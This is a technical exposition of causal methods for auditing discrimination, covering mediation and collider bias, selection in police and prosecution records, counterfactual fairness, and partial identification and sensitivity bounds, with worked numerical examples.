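The university admits 500 men and 500 women, so the auditor correctly finds a total effect of zero. Within each department, however, the admission rate for men is 11.4 percentage points lower than for women, because department is a collider on the path A → M ← U → Y. Few women from outside the state choose science, so a woman who does choose it very probably lives in the state. Many men choose science wherever they live. As a result, 64% of the men who choose science are residents, compared with 83% of the women, and a similar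 imbalance occurs in arts.

Here, the formulas for natural effects give two false findings. The direct effect of being a man appears to be −11.4 points. The indirect effect appears to be 0.4 × 28.6 = 11.4 points, because men choose science 40 points more often and science appears to raise a woman's chance of admission by 28.6 points. The two errors cancel, so the total is right. An auditor who relied on these findings would wrongly report that the university penalises men and that their choice of department makes up for it.

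The same bias can hide real discrimination. If the university added 11.4 percentage points to every man's chance of admission, men and women would have equal admission rates within each department. An auditor who compared only those rates would wrongly conclude that the university did not discriminate.

In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, used the real Berkeley data to compare men and women within departments. They concluded that the apparent bias against women came mostly from women applying to departments that rejected more applicants of both sexes. The statistician William Kruskal wrote to Bickel that the comparison could mislead if some other factor, such as state of residence, influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision. He invented an example of a university that discriminated even though its admission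 rates within departments showed no sign of it. A 1977 collection edited by William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller reprinted the study and the correspondence. Kruskal's objection does not prove that Berkeley discriminated, but anyone who relies on the department figures needs evidence beyond the admission rates to argue that no such factor was missing.

### Why experiments may not separate the effects

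If a hidden factor links A with M or Y, an experimenter could remove the link by assigning A at random. Random assignment would not remove the link that a hidden common cause creates between M and Y. This matters because the natural direct effect depends on the decision a person would receive as a man with the qualifications that person would have as a woman.

To see the problem, imagine two firms whose applicants are of two types in equal numbers. Nobody can observe an applicant's type, but it affects both who gets a certificate and whom the firm hires:

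| | Firm 1, type 1 | Firm 1, type 2 | Firm 2, type 1 | Firm 2, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a certificate as a woman | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a certificate as a man | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Would get a job as a man with a certificate | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would get a job as a man without one | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Both firms hire a random half of the women. If we made all the applicants men, half would have certificates and neither firm would hire anyone. If we also gave every man a certificate, or took all the certificates away, each firm would hire half the men. So no experiment on sex and certificates can tell the firms apart. But if each firm treated all its applicants as men while they kept the certificates they would have as women, firm 1 would hire everyone and firm 2 would hire no one. Since each firm hires half the women, the natural direct effect of being a man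 is +50 points at firm 1 and −50 at firm 2.

The hiring rules are absurd, but the proof only needs them to be possible. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, characterise all the counterfactuals that cannot be determined even from the results of every possible experiment. A counterfactual is one of these if it gives one variable two conflicting values and both values feed into the same c-component. Here A is "man" for the decision and "woman" for the certificate, and the hidden type puts the decision and the certificate in one c-component. A controlled direct effect avoids the conflict because it uses only one value of A at a time. An experimenter who could set both sex and certificates could measure this effect.

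Shpitser later gave a graphical test for path-specific effects, based on what he called a *recanting district* ("district" is another name for a c-component). To apply the test, we delete A from the graph and look at the c-components that remain. A c-component is a recanting district if an arrow from A into it starts a path we want to include, and an arrow from A into it, possibly the same one, starts a path we want to exclude. Experiments can identify the effect if and only if there is no such district. When M and Y share a hidden cause, {M, Y} is a recanting district, because A → M starts the indirect path and A → Y is the direct one. A recanting witness, such as the career break in the earlier example, is the special case in which both paths start with the same arrow.

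### How selection enters police records

The problem is worse if the file contains only one value of the mediator. If the university had kept records only for science, the auditor would see admission rates of 58.6% for men and 70% for women, and would not know that the overall rates were equal.

An officer sees somebody, decides whether to stop them, and may then use force. Police records usually describe only the people who were stopped. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) treat the stop as a mediator between race and force, and the officer's unrecorded suspicion as a hidden cause of both the stop and the force. Their graph also allows for common causes of race and stops, and of race and force. For example, heavier patrols in minority neighbourhoods would link race with stops, and more heavily armed patrols there would link race with force.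 They assume that the recorded circumstances account for these two links, and examine the errors that remain.

In a simple example based on their comparison of assault with jaywalking, officers see 100 white people and 100 members of a minority committing assault, and the same numbers jaywalking. They stop everyone who commits assault, but only the jaywalkers who belong to the minority. After a stop, race makes no difference to whether they use force.

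| | White people | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 50 | 50 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 0 | 10 |
| Force per recorded stop | 50% | 30% |

If the records omit the reason for each stop, police appear to be 20 percentage points more likely to use force against white people. In fact, police used force against ten jaywalkers who would have been left alone had they been white.

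Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person in the same circumstances. Had the stopped minority members been white, a share ρ of them would have experienced no force, and the rest would have experienced it at the rate for white people. So, among minority members whom the police stopped,

effect of race on force = observed gap + ρ × (force rate in stops of white people).

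In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −20 + 0.5 × 50 = 5 percentage points, or ten people in 200 stops.

The formula needs three assumptions. All uses of force must appear in the records. The police must never stop a white person whom they would not have stopped had that person belonged to the minority. And, given the recorded circumstances, they must encounter white people and members of the minority in equivalent situations. Knox and colleagues regard the last assumption as strong but unavoidable, since without it the range of possible effects is too wide to be useful.

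### The New York figures

Knox and colleagues applied the correction to the New York Police Department's records of about five million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used these records to study racial differences in police use of force, and they kept his statistical controls, such as the precinct and the person's behaviour. Black and Hispanic people experienced some kind of force 779,894 times, mostly officers laying hands on them. A comparison of recorded stops implies that about 75,000 of these incidents, or 10%, would not have happened had the person been white. With the correction, the estimate is about 307,000, or 39%.

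Most of the difference comes from ρ, which cannot be determined from the records. Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research. From a study comparing stops with previous arrest rates for each racial group, they calculated that 32% of stops of Black people were unexplained. Another study found that stops of white people produced evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time, against 2.5% for Black people in similar situations. If stops that would have happened regardless of race produced evidence 3.8% of the time and the extra stops never did, the extra stops would have to make up 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34% of stops of Black people to bring the rate down to 2.5%. If the extra stops sometimes produced evidence, their share would have to be higher.

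The agreement between 32% and 34% is encouraging, but both figures depend on assumptions about how criminal behaviour differs between groups, and both come from stop records from the same city. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. As long as the three assumptions hold and some stops are discriminatory, the observed gap understates the effect on the minority members the police stopped.

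Knox and colleagues have since corrected two errors. An *Erratum* (2020) changes the text's estimate of how often officers push Hispanic people against a wall because of their ethnicity from 26 to 22 per 1,000 stops. A *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that some estimates for Black people used a ρ of 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32. Neither correction changes the conclusions.

An auditor might instead ask whether race affects the use of force once an officer has stopped somebody. In the example race has no such effect, but the observed gap is −20 points. The direction of the bias depends on how often officers use force in the discriminatory stops. If the officers who stop people on flimsy grounds were also the most violent, and used force in 80% of the jaywalking stops, the minority's rate would be 65% and the observed gap +15 points, although officers would still ignore race once they had made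 a stop. Knox and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that force is at least as likely in stops that would have happened regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. This assumption is plausible if the use of force depends on the seriousness of the offence, but less plausible if it depends on the officer's temperament.

### The reply from the study of prosecutors

Gaebler and colleagues accept that selection can be discriminatory but argue that later decisions can sometimes still be audited. Their main example is a prosecutor who uses a police report to decide on charges. Here A is the suspect's race as the prosecutor perceives it. The arrest happens before that perception, so it is not an effect of A and therefore not a mediator.

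The condition they need is *subset ignorability*. Among people who reach the later decision, the decision each would receive if the prosecutor perceived them as Black, or as white, must be independent of their actual perceived race, given the recorded characteristics C:

Y(a) is independent of A, given C and arrest.

If comparable Black and white suspects exist for every value of C, the auditor can then adjust for C in the usual way. Gaebler and colleagues prove that subset ignorability is weaker than sequential ignorability, a common assumption in mediation studies. A record of everything that influenced the prosecutor is enough for subset ignorability, but sequential ignorability would also require the auditor to have recorded the common causes of race and arrest, and of arrest and charging.

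They tested this on simulated data in which officers discriminated both in their arrests and in their reports. When the auditor had the reports, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect of race on charging 94% to 96% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Without the reports, the intervals contained it 1% to 30% of the time.

Gaebler and colleagues then examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details, Black suspects were 0.8 percentage points less likely to face charges, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.2. The data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers acknowledge that subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly.

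### Is subset ignorability an accident?

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to an earlier draft of that paper, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that subset ignorability would hold in police data only by coincidence. Even if officers encountered white people and minorities at random, the records would contain a different mixture of encounters for each group. Stops of minorities would include both assaults and jaywalking, while stops of white people would consist of assaults and perhaps some stops that officers would not make of minorities. Subset ignorability would require the average potential for force to be the same in both mixtures. If officers never discriminate against white people when making stops, they would have to be just as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault.

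Knox and colleagues prove that when the groups also differ before any stop, the estimate is unbiased only if the bias from these differences exactly cancels the bias from selection. As with the equal dismissal rates in the teacher example, such an exact cancellation has probability zero.

The argument is sound for a graph in which a hidden factor influences both the stop and the use of force. But Knox and colleagues also list graphs in which subset ignorability holds without any coincidence, either because race does not affect who enters the records or because no unrecorded factor influences both selection and the later decision. They consider these graphs implausible for the use of force, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, in the same mood and with the same suspicions.

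The second possibility is much more credible for a prosecutor who works only from paperwork, because whatever the officer saw can influence the charge only through the report. If the auditor has the report, conditioning on it blocks that path. Subset ignorability then follows from the graph, so the objection about exact cancellation does not apply. In the revised version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues call measuring discrimination "challenging" when one person makes both decisions, and give the use of force as their example. The two sides therefore disagree less about the use of force than the tone of their exchange suggests.

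They also measure different things. In the jaywalking example, the effect of race after a stop is zero. An auditor who had the reason for each stop could confirm this for assaults but not for jaywalking, where there would be no white people to compare and positivity would fail. In both cases, the auditor would miss the ten people who experienced force only because an officer had stopped them for their race. An auditor can leave out the arrests when asking whether a prosecutor discriminates, but needs to include them when asking how race affects a person's chance of facing charges.

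### Selection and counterfactual fairness

Fawkes and colleagues find a similar problem in methods for making predictions fair. For example, Kusner and colleagues' model of law students has to estimate what grades and test scores a man would have had as a woman. In a Markovian model where nothing influences sex, if the men who applied had been women, they would have had the same range of scores as the women who applied.

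In the whole population this is reasonable, because sex at birth is nearly random. It is much less reasonable for law school applicants. Some of the men might never have gone to college or taken the entrance test if they had been born women, and in the 1950s most of them probably would not have. Fawkes and colleagues also give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who reaches law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have been without it too. But the model treats this person as equivalent to an average applicant without the disability, so it fails to correct for the disadvantage.

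The model requires that, among people in the file, the characteristics each person would have with a given value of A are independent of their actual A. Fawkes and colleagues call this ignorability under selection. They assume that a Markovian model describes the whole population and that no variable in the model influences A. They prove that a model of the same kind can give the correct counterfactuals for the people in the file if and only if ignorability under selection holds. It holds if the file covers everyone or is a random sample. Otherwise, it generally requires another exact balance.

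An auditor can sometimes prove that ignorability under selection fails. The Adult income data include everyone in a set of census records who met certain criteria, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Fawkes and colleagues calculated that women were only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the data. If ignorability under selection held, changing a person's sex would change their chance of being included by this same ratio, whatever their other characteristics. A woman who met the criteria was certain to be included, so as a man she would have to be included with probability 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible. Data that pass this test may still violate the condition.

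Because of this failure, published estimates of path-specific effects in these data are not guaranteed to be correct. The failure also weakens what counterfactual fairness guarantees. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if a predictor is counterfactually fair according to a causal model, its predictions have the same distribution for men and women in the data. If the model's counterfactuals are wrong, the predictor is guaranteed only to have this equal distribution.

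Their objection concerns the effect of a person's sex from birth. If the question is about sex at the moment of application, Fawkes and colleagues note that the right counterfactual changes only the sex on the application, so the test scores should stay the same.

### How often the conditions hold

Nobody has counted how often records satisfy these conditions, which would take more than the records themselves. Researchers disagree about how often they do, and base their judgments on what they know about how people make decisions.

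Knox and colleagues think the conditions almost never hold in data on police stops. They quote the economists James Heckman and Steven Durlauf, who call the analysis of such data "a classic route to selection bias". Fawkes and colleagues are also doubtful about the datasets that researchers use to study fair prediction. Most of these datasets cover only people who applied for something or met some criterion, and few studies justify treating the data as if they covered everyone.

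Gaebler and colleagues reply that almost every observational study relies on a similar assumption, and that it can be close enough to the truth when the records are detailed. Many prosecutors' offices keep thorough case files. Given one case that led to charges and one that did not, their model gave the first a higher probability of charges 86% of the time. This accuracy provides limited support, because a model can predict most decisions well even when it lacks a factor strongly associated with race. They also cite two studies that provide better support, an experiment that varied the suspect's race in descriptions given to prosecutors and a field study in which an office concealed race from its prosecutors. Both found little or no evidence of bias in charging. However, these studies covered other offices, and a large study of federal cases found that prosecutors treated Black and white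 defendants differently when bringing charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences.

Estimating causal effects from records of past decisions is more justified when a separate person decides from a written file that the auditor can also read. Credit applications, anonymous examinations and some charging decisions come close to this. Scepticism is more justified for interviews and police encounters, because much of what the decision-maker noticed never reaches the file.

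Estimating the total effect of sex requires less information. If the file covers everyone who applied, and the question is how sex affected those applicants' outcomes, the auditor can ignore unrecorded interviews, because they are either mediators or causes unrelated to sex. The main remaining worry is that men and women may differ in how they decide whether to apply. Suppose women apply to a firm only when they are very well qualified, because they expect prejudice, while men apply more freely. The firm could then hire equal shares of male and female applicants and still discriminate against women, and its file would not show how many women had decided not to apply.

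## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the effect is not identified

Even when records do not determine an effect, they rule out some values of it. *Partial identification* means working out which values remain. The auditor can then add assumptions one at a time and see how far each narrows the range. In *sensitivity analysis*, the auditor assumes that hidden confounding is no stronger than some level, and computes the range for several such levels.

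### Bounds without assumptions about hidden causes

Take again the file of 400 men and 400 women, of whom the firm hired 40% and 60%. Three firms with different effects could all have produced it. To find the hiring rate if all applicants were men, we need the men's rate, which is on file, and the rate the women would have had as men, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same goes for the men if all applicants were women. So

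- P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) is between 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0% = 20% and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%
- P(Y = 1 | do(a0)) is between 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0% = 30% and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%

The total effect of being a man is therefore at least 20 − 80 = −60 points and at most 70 − 30 = +40 points.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, they are always 100 points wide, half the width of the −100 to +100 range possible without any records. They also always include zero, because a firm that ignores sex could have hired the same people for some hidden reason. An auditor therefore needs to add assumptions even to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

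### Balke and Pearl's linear programme

In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found a general way to compute such bounds. However complicated the hidden causes are, they affect the decision only by making each applicant one of four types: hired either way, hired only as a man, hired only as a woman, or rejected either way. Two sexes and four types give eight unknown shares, and the records give four equations. For example, the men the firm hired are 20% of all applicants, so the share who are men hired either way and the share who are men hired only as men add up to 20%.

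The total effect is the share of applicants the firm would hire only as men minus the share it would hire only as women. Linear programming can find the exact largest and smallest values of this difference that satisfy the equations. The effect is largest, at +40 points, if the firm would hire all the hired men (20% of applicants) and all the rejected women (another 20%) only as men. It is smallest, at −60 points, if the firm would hire all the rejected men (30%) and all the hired women (30%) only as women. No narrower range would be correct, because every set of shares that satisfies the equations describes a possible firm.

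For the bow graph, this only confirms what we already had. The method becomes useful when the graph leaves out edges, because each missing edge restricts the shares further. Suppose again that the firm advertises on two websites, and that the site affects the decision only through the applicants' sex and shares no hidden common cause with the decision. Such a variable is called an *instrument*. Each site supplies half the applicants, and men make up 90% of applicants at one site and 10% at the other. At both sites, the firm hires 40% of the men and 60% of the women, so the overall file is the same as before.

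At the first site, hired men make up 0.9 × 40% = 36% of applicants. Women make up the other 10% of applicants, so the site's hiring rate if everyone were a man is between 36% and 46%. That rate must be the same at the second site, because the site makes no difference except through sex. The same reasoning at the second site puts the rate if everyone were a woman between 54% and 64%. The effect of being a man is then between 36 − 64 = −28 and 46 − 54 = −8 points, so the auditor can conclude that the firm favours women. The linear programme gives the same range here but can give a narrower one in other cases.

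The result depends heavily on how different the sites are. If men made up 80% of applicants at one site and 20% at the other instead, the range would be −36 to +4. But a site whose readers are nearly all men probably differs from the other in more than sex, and if its readers also have different experience, the assumption fails.

### Bounds on counterfactual fairness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, applied the linear programme to fairness measures. Their method covers total, direct and indirect effects as well as counterfactual fairness, and can compute each for people with a particular record.

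The Berkeley model illustrates what this can achieve. There, 50% of women choose science and 70% would do so as men, but the records do not show which women would change their choice. Even if every woman who chose arts would have chosen science as a man, they would supply only 50 of the 70 points. The other 20 must come from women who did choose science, so at least 40% of those women would have chosen it as men too. Similarly, at least 40% of the women who chose arts would have switched. In both groups, the share who would choose science as men is between 40% and 100%, and the admission rate as men is between 38% and 80%:

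| | Actual admission rate | Rate as men | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who chose science | 80% | 38% to 80% | −42 to 0 points |
| Women who chose arts | 10% | 38% to 80% | +28 to +70 points |

The two models used earlier to show that counterfactual fairness is unidentifiable give the two ends of these ranges. The auditor cannot tell whether being a man would have made a difference to the women who chose science. But the women who chose arts would have gained at least 28 points had they been men, so the admissions process was not counterfactually fair to them.

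Wu and colleagues turn this into a rule with three verdicts. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 10 points. The decision is fair if the whole range is within the tolerance, and unfair if the whole range is outside it on one side. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the decision is fair.

In simulated data without hidden common causes, one path-specific effect was 17.9 points. The method gave a range of 17.7 to 18.4, while an earlier method had given −26.1 to +26.6. In the Adult income data, the method gave ranges for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. With a tolerance of 10 points, the verdict was "unfair" for four groups, "fair" for one and unsettled for three.

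When the simulated data contained a hidden common cause, the ranges always included the true effect, but each was 100 points wide. For one group, the true effect was 15.1 points and the range was −45.5 to +54.5. The method computed the best possible bounds, but they were no narrower than those we found without a graph.

Computing time is another limit, because the number of response types grows very quickly with the number of parents a variable has. A yes-or-no decision has four types with one yes-or-no parent, 256 with three and 65,536 with four. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the lack of identification need response types, which makes the problem much smaller.

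### The marginal sensitivity model

If no instrument is available, the auditor can instead assume that hidden confounding is limited. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, define a sensitivity model as a set of distributions that all match the records and in which hidden confounding stays below a chosen level. A widely used example is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics C, learning the hidden cause U would change the odds that someone is a man by at most a factor of Λ:

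1/Λ ≤ [P(a1 | c, u) / P(a0 | c, u)] ÷ [P(a1 | c) / P(a0 | c)] ≤ Λ

It also assumes that C and U together account for all the confounding. If Λ = 1, U is unrelated to sex and nothing is confounded. As Λ grows without limit, the bounds approach those obtained without assumptions.

By Bayes' rule, the middle expression is the share of men who have the value u divided by the share of women who have it. So Λ = 2 means that no hidden trait is more than twice as common in one sex as in the other. Whether the firm would hire someone as a man depends, apart from chance, only on hidden traits, so the same limit applies to it. For the file of 800 applicants with Λ = 2, this gives the following ranges:

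- The firm hired 40% of the men and rejected 60%. As men, between 20% and 80% of the women would have been hired, and between 30% and 120% rejected. Since the two shares add up to 100%, between 20% and 70% would have been hired.
- The firm hired 60% of the women and rejected 40%. As women, between 30% and 120% of the men would have been hired, and between 20% and 80% rejected. So between 30% and 80% would have been hired.

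Averaging these with the recorded rates gives a P(Y = 1 | do(a1)) between 30% and 55%, and a P(Y = 1 | do(a0)) between 45% and 70%. The effect of being a man is between 30 − 70 = −40 and 55 − 45 = +10 points.

With Λ = 1.5, at most 60% of the women would have been hired as men, and at least 40% of the men would have been hired as women. Both interventional rates can then be 50%, so the effect can be zero. For other values of Λ, the same steps give:

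| Λ | Smallest effect of being a man | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −20 |
| 1.25 | −28 | −10 |
| 1.5 | −33 | 0 |
| 2 | −40 | +10 |
| 3 | −47 | +20 |
| No limit | −60 | +40 |

At Λ = 1.5, the whole gap could arise at a firm where sex has no effect on hiring. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men have some unrecorded qualification, and the firm hires everyone who has it and nobody else. The qualification then accounts for the whole gap, and the ratio of the two shares is 60/40 = 1.5.

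The model limits how closely the hidden cause is linked with sex, but not how strongly it influences the decision, so the range is cautious. In the earlier example, 75% of women but only 25% of men applied for urgent posts, which corresponds to Λ = 3. But at the firm that ignored sex, urgency explained the gap and no more, because it changed an applicant's chances by only 40 percentage points.

The table also ignores sampling error. With 800 applicants, the observed gap of −20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −27 to −13. If we allow for this error, the range reaches zero when Λ is about 1.3.

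### Judging whether Λ is plausible

Λ cannot be estimated from the records, so somebody has to judge which values are plausible. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes the oldest argument of this kind, which Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made in 1959 in reply to the suggestion that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so to explain this difference the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which Cornfield thought implausible. Researchers later found a gene variant that influences both, but it multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. In the hiring file, the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.5, and a hidden trait 1.5 times as common among women is not hard to imagine.

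Zhang and Small recommend a simple check that needs only a published confidence interval. For the hiring file, the interval would include zero only if hidden factors alone made the women's hiring rate at least 13 points higher than the men's. Anyone who knows the firm can then consider whether that is likely.

An auditor can also compare Λ with recorded variables. Suppose the file also shows that 55% of the women and 45% of the men applied for part-time posts, a ratio of 1.22. To explain the whole gap, a hidden trait would have to be more unevenly distributed between the sexes than applications for part-time posts are, and also determine the outcome of almost every application.

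Zhang and Small show how such a comparison works in a study of women who had lost a sibling in childhood. These women completed 0.52 fewer years of education than other women, after adjustment for recorded factors. The study did not record whether the dead sibling had been disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years of education. If a sibling's disability has no larger an effect than this, it cannot explain the whole 0.52-year difference. But the comparison is inconclusive once sampling error is included, because the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap.

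The comparison can also mislead badly. In 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than matched patients who did not, with a confidence interval of 100 to 220 days. They had matched patients by age, sex, cancer site and tumour type, but had not recorded the stage of the disease. There was evidence that doctors had classed the vitamin C patients as terminally ill much earlier in their illness, which could explain a difference of 100 days, even though a hidden factor that large may seem implausible. Several randomised trials later found no effect.

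A recorded variable is a good benchmark for an unrecorded one only if the two are similar. In an audit there is particular reason to doubt that they are, because the firm decides what to record. Personnel files tend to contain things that are easy to write down, such as age and certificates, while the interviewer's impression may matter far more. A benchmark based on postcode is little help in judging how much that impression matters. The auditor should name the most important factors that could be missing and choose a benchmark for each, rather than assume that none is stronger than the strongest recorded variable.

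### Testing predictors that are meant to be fair

Early work on sensitivity in fairness concerned new predictors rather than past decisions. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, returned to the model that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam, which assumes that the background factors, or errors, of the two scores are independent. They allowed the errors a correlation p, refitted the model, and used it to generate each student's scores under a different race. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the original predictor's results for the actual and counterfactual scores.

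If p is zero, the predictor is fair by construction. Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect the initial jump comes from a slightly wrong model and the final rise from numerical problems. They found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work and allowed all three errors to be correlated.

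We can learn only a limited amount from these curves because the hidden cause links the two scores with each other but not with race, so the total effect of race on each score remains identifiable. If all the equations were linear and fitted without a penalty on large coefficients, the measure would stay at zero for every p. The curves therefore reflect the non-linear parts of the model and the way it was fitted. A hidden cause linked with race itself, such as family wealth, would be a harder test. Kilbertus and colleagues also report that two ordinary predictors did worse at every level of confounding, but they scored those predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, which is a different quantity.

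In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) use the Standard Fairness Model but allow hidden common causes of the attribute A and Y, of A and M, and of A and C. They rewrite the direct, indirect and spurious effects in terms of quantities that each involve only one intervention, then bound each quantity with a generalised marginal sensitivity model. With equal numbers of men and women and a sensitivity level of 2, their condition requires a hidden trait to be between two thirds and four thirds as common among men as among all applicants, which is the same as Λ = 2.

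They also trained a neural network to make accurate predictions while keeping the worst-case value of each effect close to zero. In one set of simulated data, the ranges were:

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

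The improvement over the second network is modest. Its direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about as large as the improvement. In data from a US survey of prisoners, an ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences. This shows that the training worked, but not how much of the original difference came from discrimination.

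The framework does not allow for a hidden common cause of M and Y, such as state residence in the university example, so an auditor who expects one needs different bounds.

### Auditing past decisions with data from before they began

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) examines decisions that people have already made, rather than predictors. It asks whether people who need a scarce resource receive it at equal rates in every group. For a drug, this rate is the share treated among patients who would die without it. We cannot observe that share directly, because we cannot see whether treated patients would have died without the drug.

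The method uses records from before the drug existed, which show how risk depends on patients' recorded characteristics. Suppose these records imply that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and that doctors treated 50 of the 100. At most ten of those 50 would have survived anyway, so the doctors treated at least 40 of the 90 who needed the drug. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 40/90 = 44% and 50/90 = 56%, even if the doctors relied on information missing from the records. The range narrows if we calculate it separately for patients with different characteristics and then average the results.

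Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, using a US database of 18.4 million patients, of whom 7.1 million had tested positive. Without further assumptions the bounds were useless, because few patients die and doctors treated more people than would have died. They then assumed that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment rates differ by at most a factor of γ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive untreated. The range for Black patients was entirely below the range for white patients up to γ = 1.11, and entirely below the range for Asian patients up to γ = 1.21.

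As a benchmark, they calculated that having diabetes changed the probability of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09, and concluded that a hidden variable would have to be more influential than diabetes to explain the disparity. The comparison is correct, but 1.11 is a low threshold. Doctors were supposed to give Paxlovid to patients at high risk. If they noticed signs of risk that are missing from the database, patients who would have died could easily have been more than 11% more likely to receive it. The comparison between white and Black patients is therefore fragile.

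The method also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the risk without treatment stayed the same after the drug arrived. This assumption needs checking because Paxlovid became available in the United States in December 2021, just as the Omicron variant was spreading. Still, the approach suits other audits in which a new benefit or service begins on a known date and reliable earlier records exist.

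### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Hidden common causes are only one weakness of administrative data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined three others:

- Proxy labels: the file records something other than the outcome of interest, such as a performance review instead of performance.
- Selection: the file covers only some of the relevant people.
- Other policies of the institution: for instance, a bank may charge some borrowers more interest, which makes them less likely to repay.

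They looked for these problems in 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

Fawkes and colleagues computed the consequences with a program called autobounds, which Dean Knox, Jonathan Mummolo and Ilya Shpitser helped to develop. It extends Balke and Pearl's method to nonlinear problems. The auditor needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. On each dataset, Fawkes and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor to satisfy common fairness criteria, then calculated how badly the criteria could fail as the problems in the data grew. They trained one predictor on the Adult data to have equal error rates for both groups. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true difference in error rates could be as large as is mathematically possible.

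Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, was the most robust criterion, and predictive parity, which requires those selected from each group to succeed equally often, was the least robust. For example, suppose a bank approves 100 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and its records show that 80 of those 100 repaid. If 5% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all 50 errors could be among the approved applicants, so the true repayment rate could be as low as 30%. The approval rate would still be 10%, because it does not depend on the labels.

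This robustness does not make demographic parity better evidence about discrimination, because equal observed rates can hide an effect, as in the teacher example. Fawkes and colleagues also warn that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can create false confidence. In data on reoffending, leaving out one arrow in the causal graph made it possible to identify an error rate that could otherwise only be bounded. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones produce the result.

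### Methods from 2026

Recent work has made sensitivity analysis faster and its assumptions easier to discuss. Javurek and colleagues observe that researchers often run it only as a final check, because each new dataset, question or level of confounding requires a new computation. They trained a neural network on simulated datasets for which they had calculated the bounds. The network can then estimate the bounds for a new dataset and level of confounding in a single step. An auditor could use it to examine many groups and levels of confounding quickly. But the estimated bounds could be too narrow for a dataset unlike the training data, so the auditor should directly calculate any bound that a verdict depends on.

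Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, object that a limit on odds is hard to interpret. They instead suppose that people fall into a number of hidden types, such as skill levels, and ask how the bounds change with that number. Above a certain number, the bounds become a version of Manski's. In a well-known dataset on job training, the data allowed two, three or four types. Three or four types gave the wide Manski-type bounds. With two types, the average effect could only be 0.28 or 0.56, whereas a standard regression gave about 0.07.

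Their main method assumes that outcomes within each type follow a bell curve, so it is better suited to pay than to hiring decisions. An auditor may find it easier to ask a firm how many kinds of vacancy it has than to ask about Λ. However, the narrow result for two types depends on both the number of types and the shape of the curves, and a personnel manager cannot confirm the shape.

### Should audits have to report a range?

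*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes making uncertainty about hidden causes part of an audit report. An institution would publish its causal graph before it starts using a system and mark which paths from the attribute to the decision are acceptable, so it could not change its explanation after a complaint. Audits would report how many decisions change when the attribute acts only along the unacceptable paths, and would repeat the estimate for several strengths of hidden confounding.

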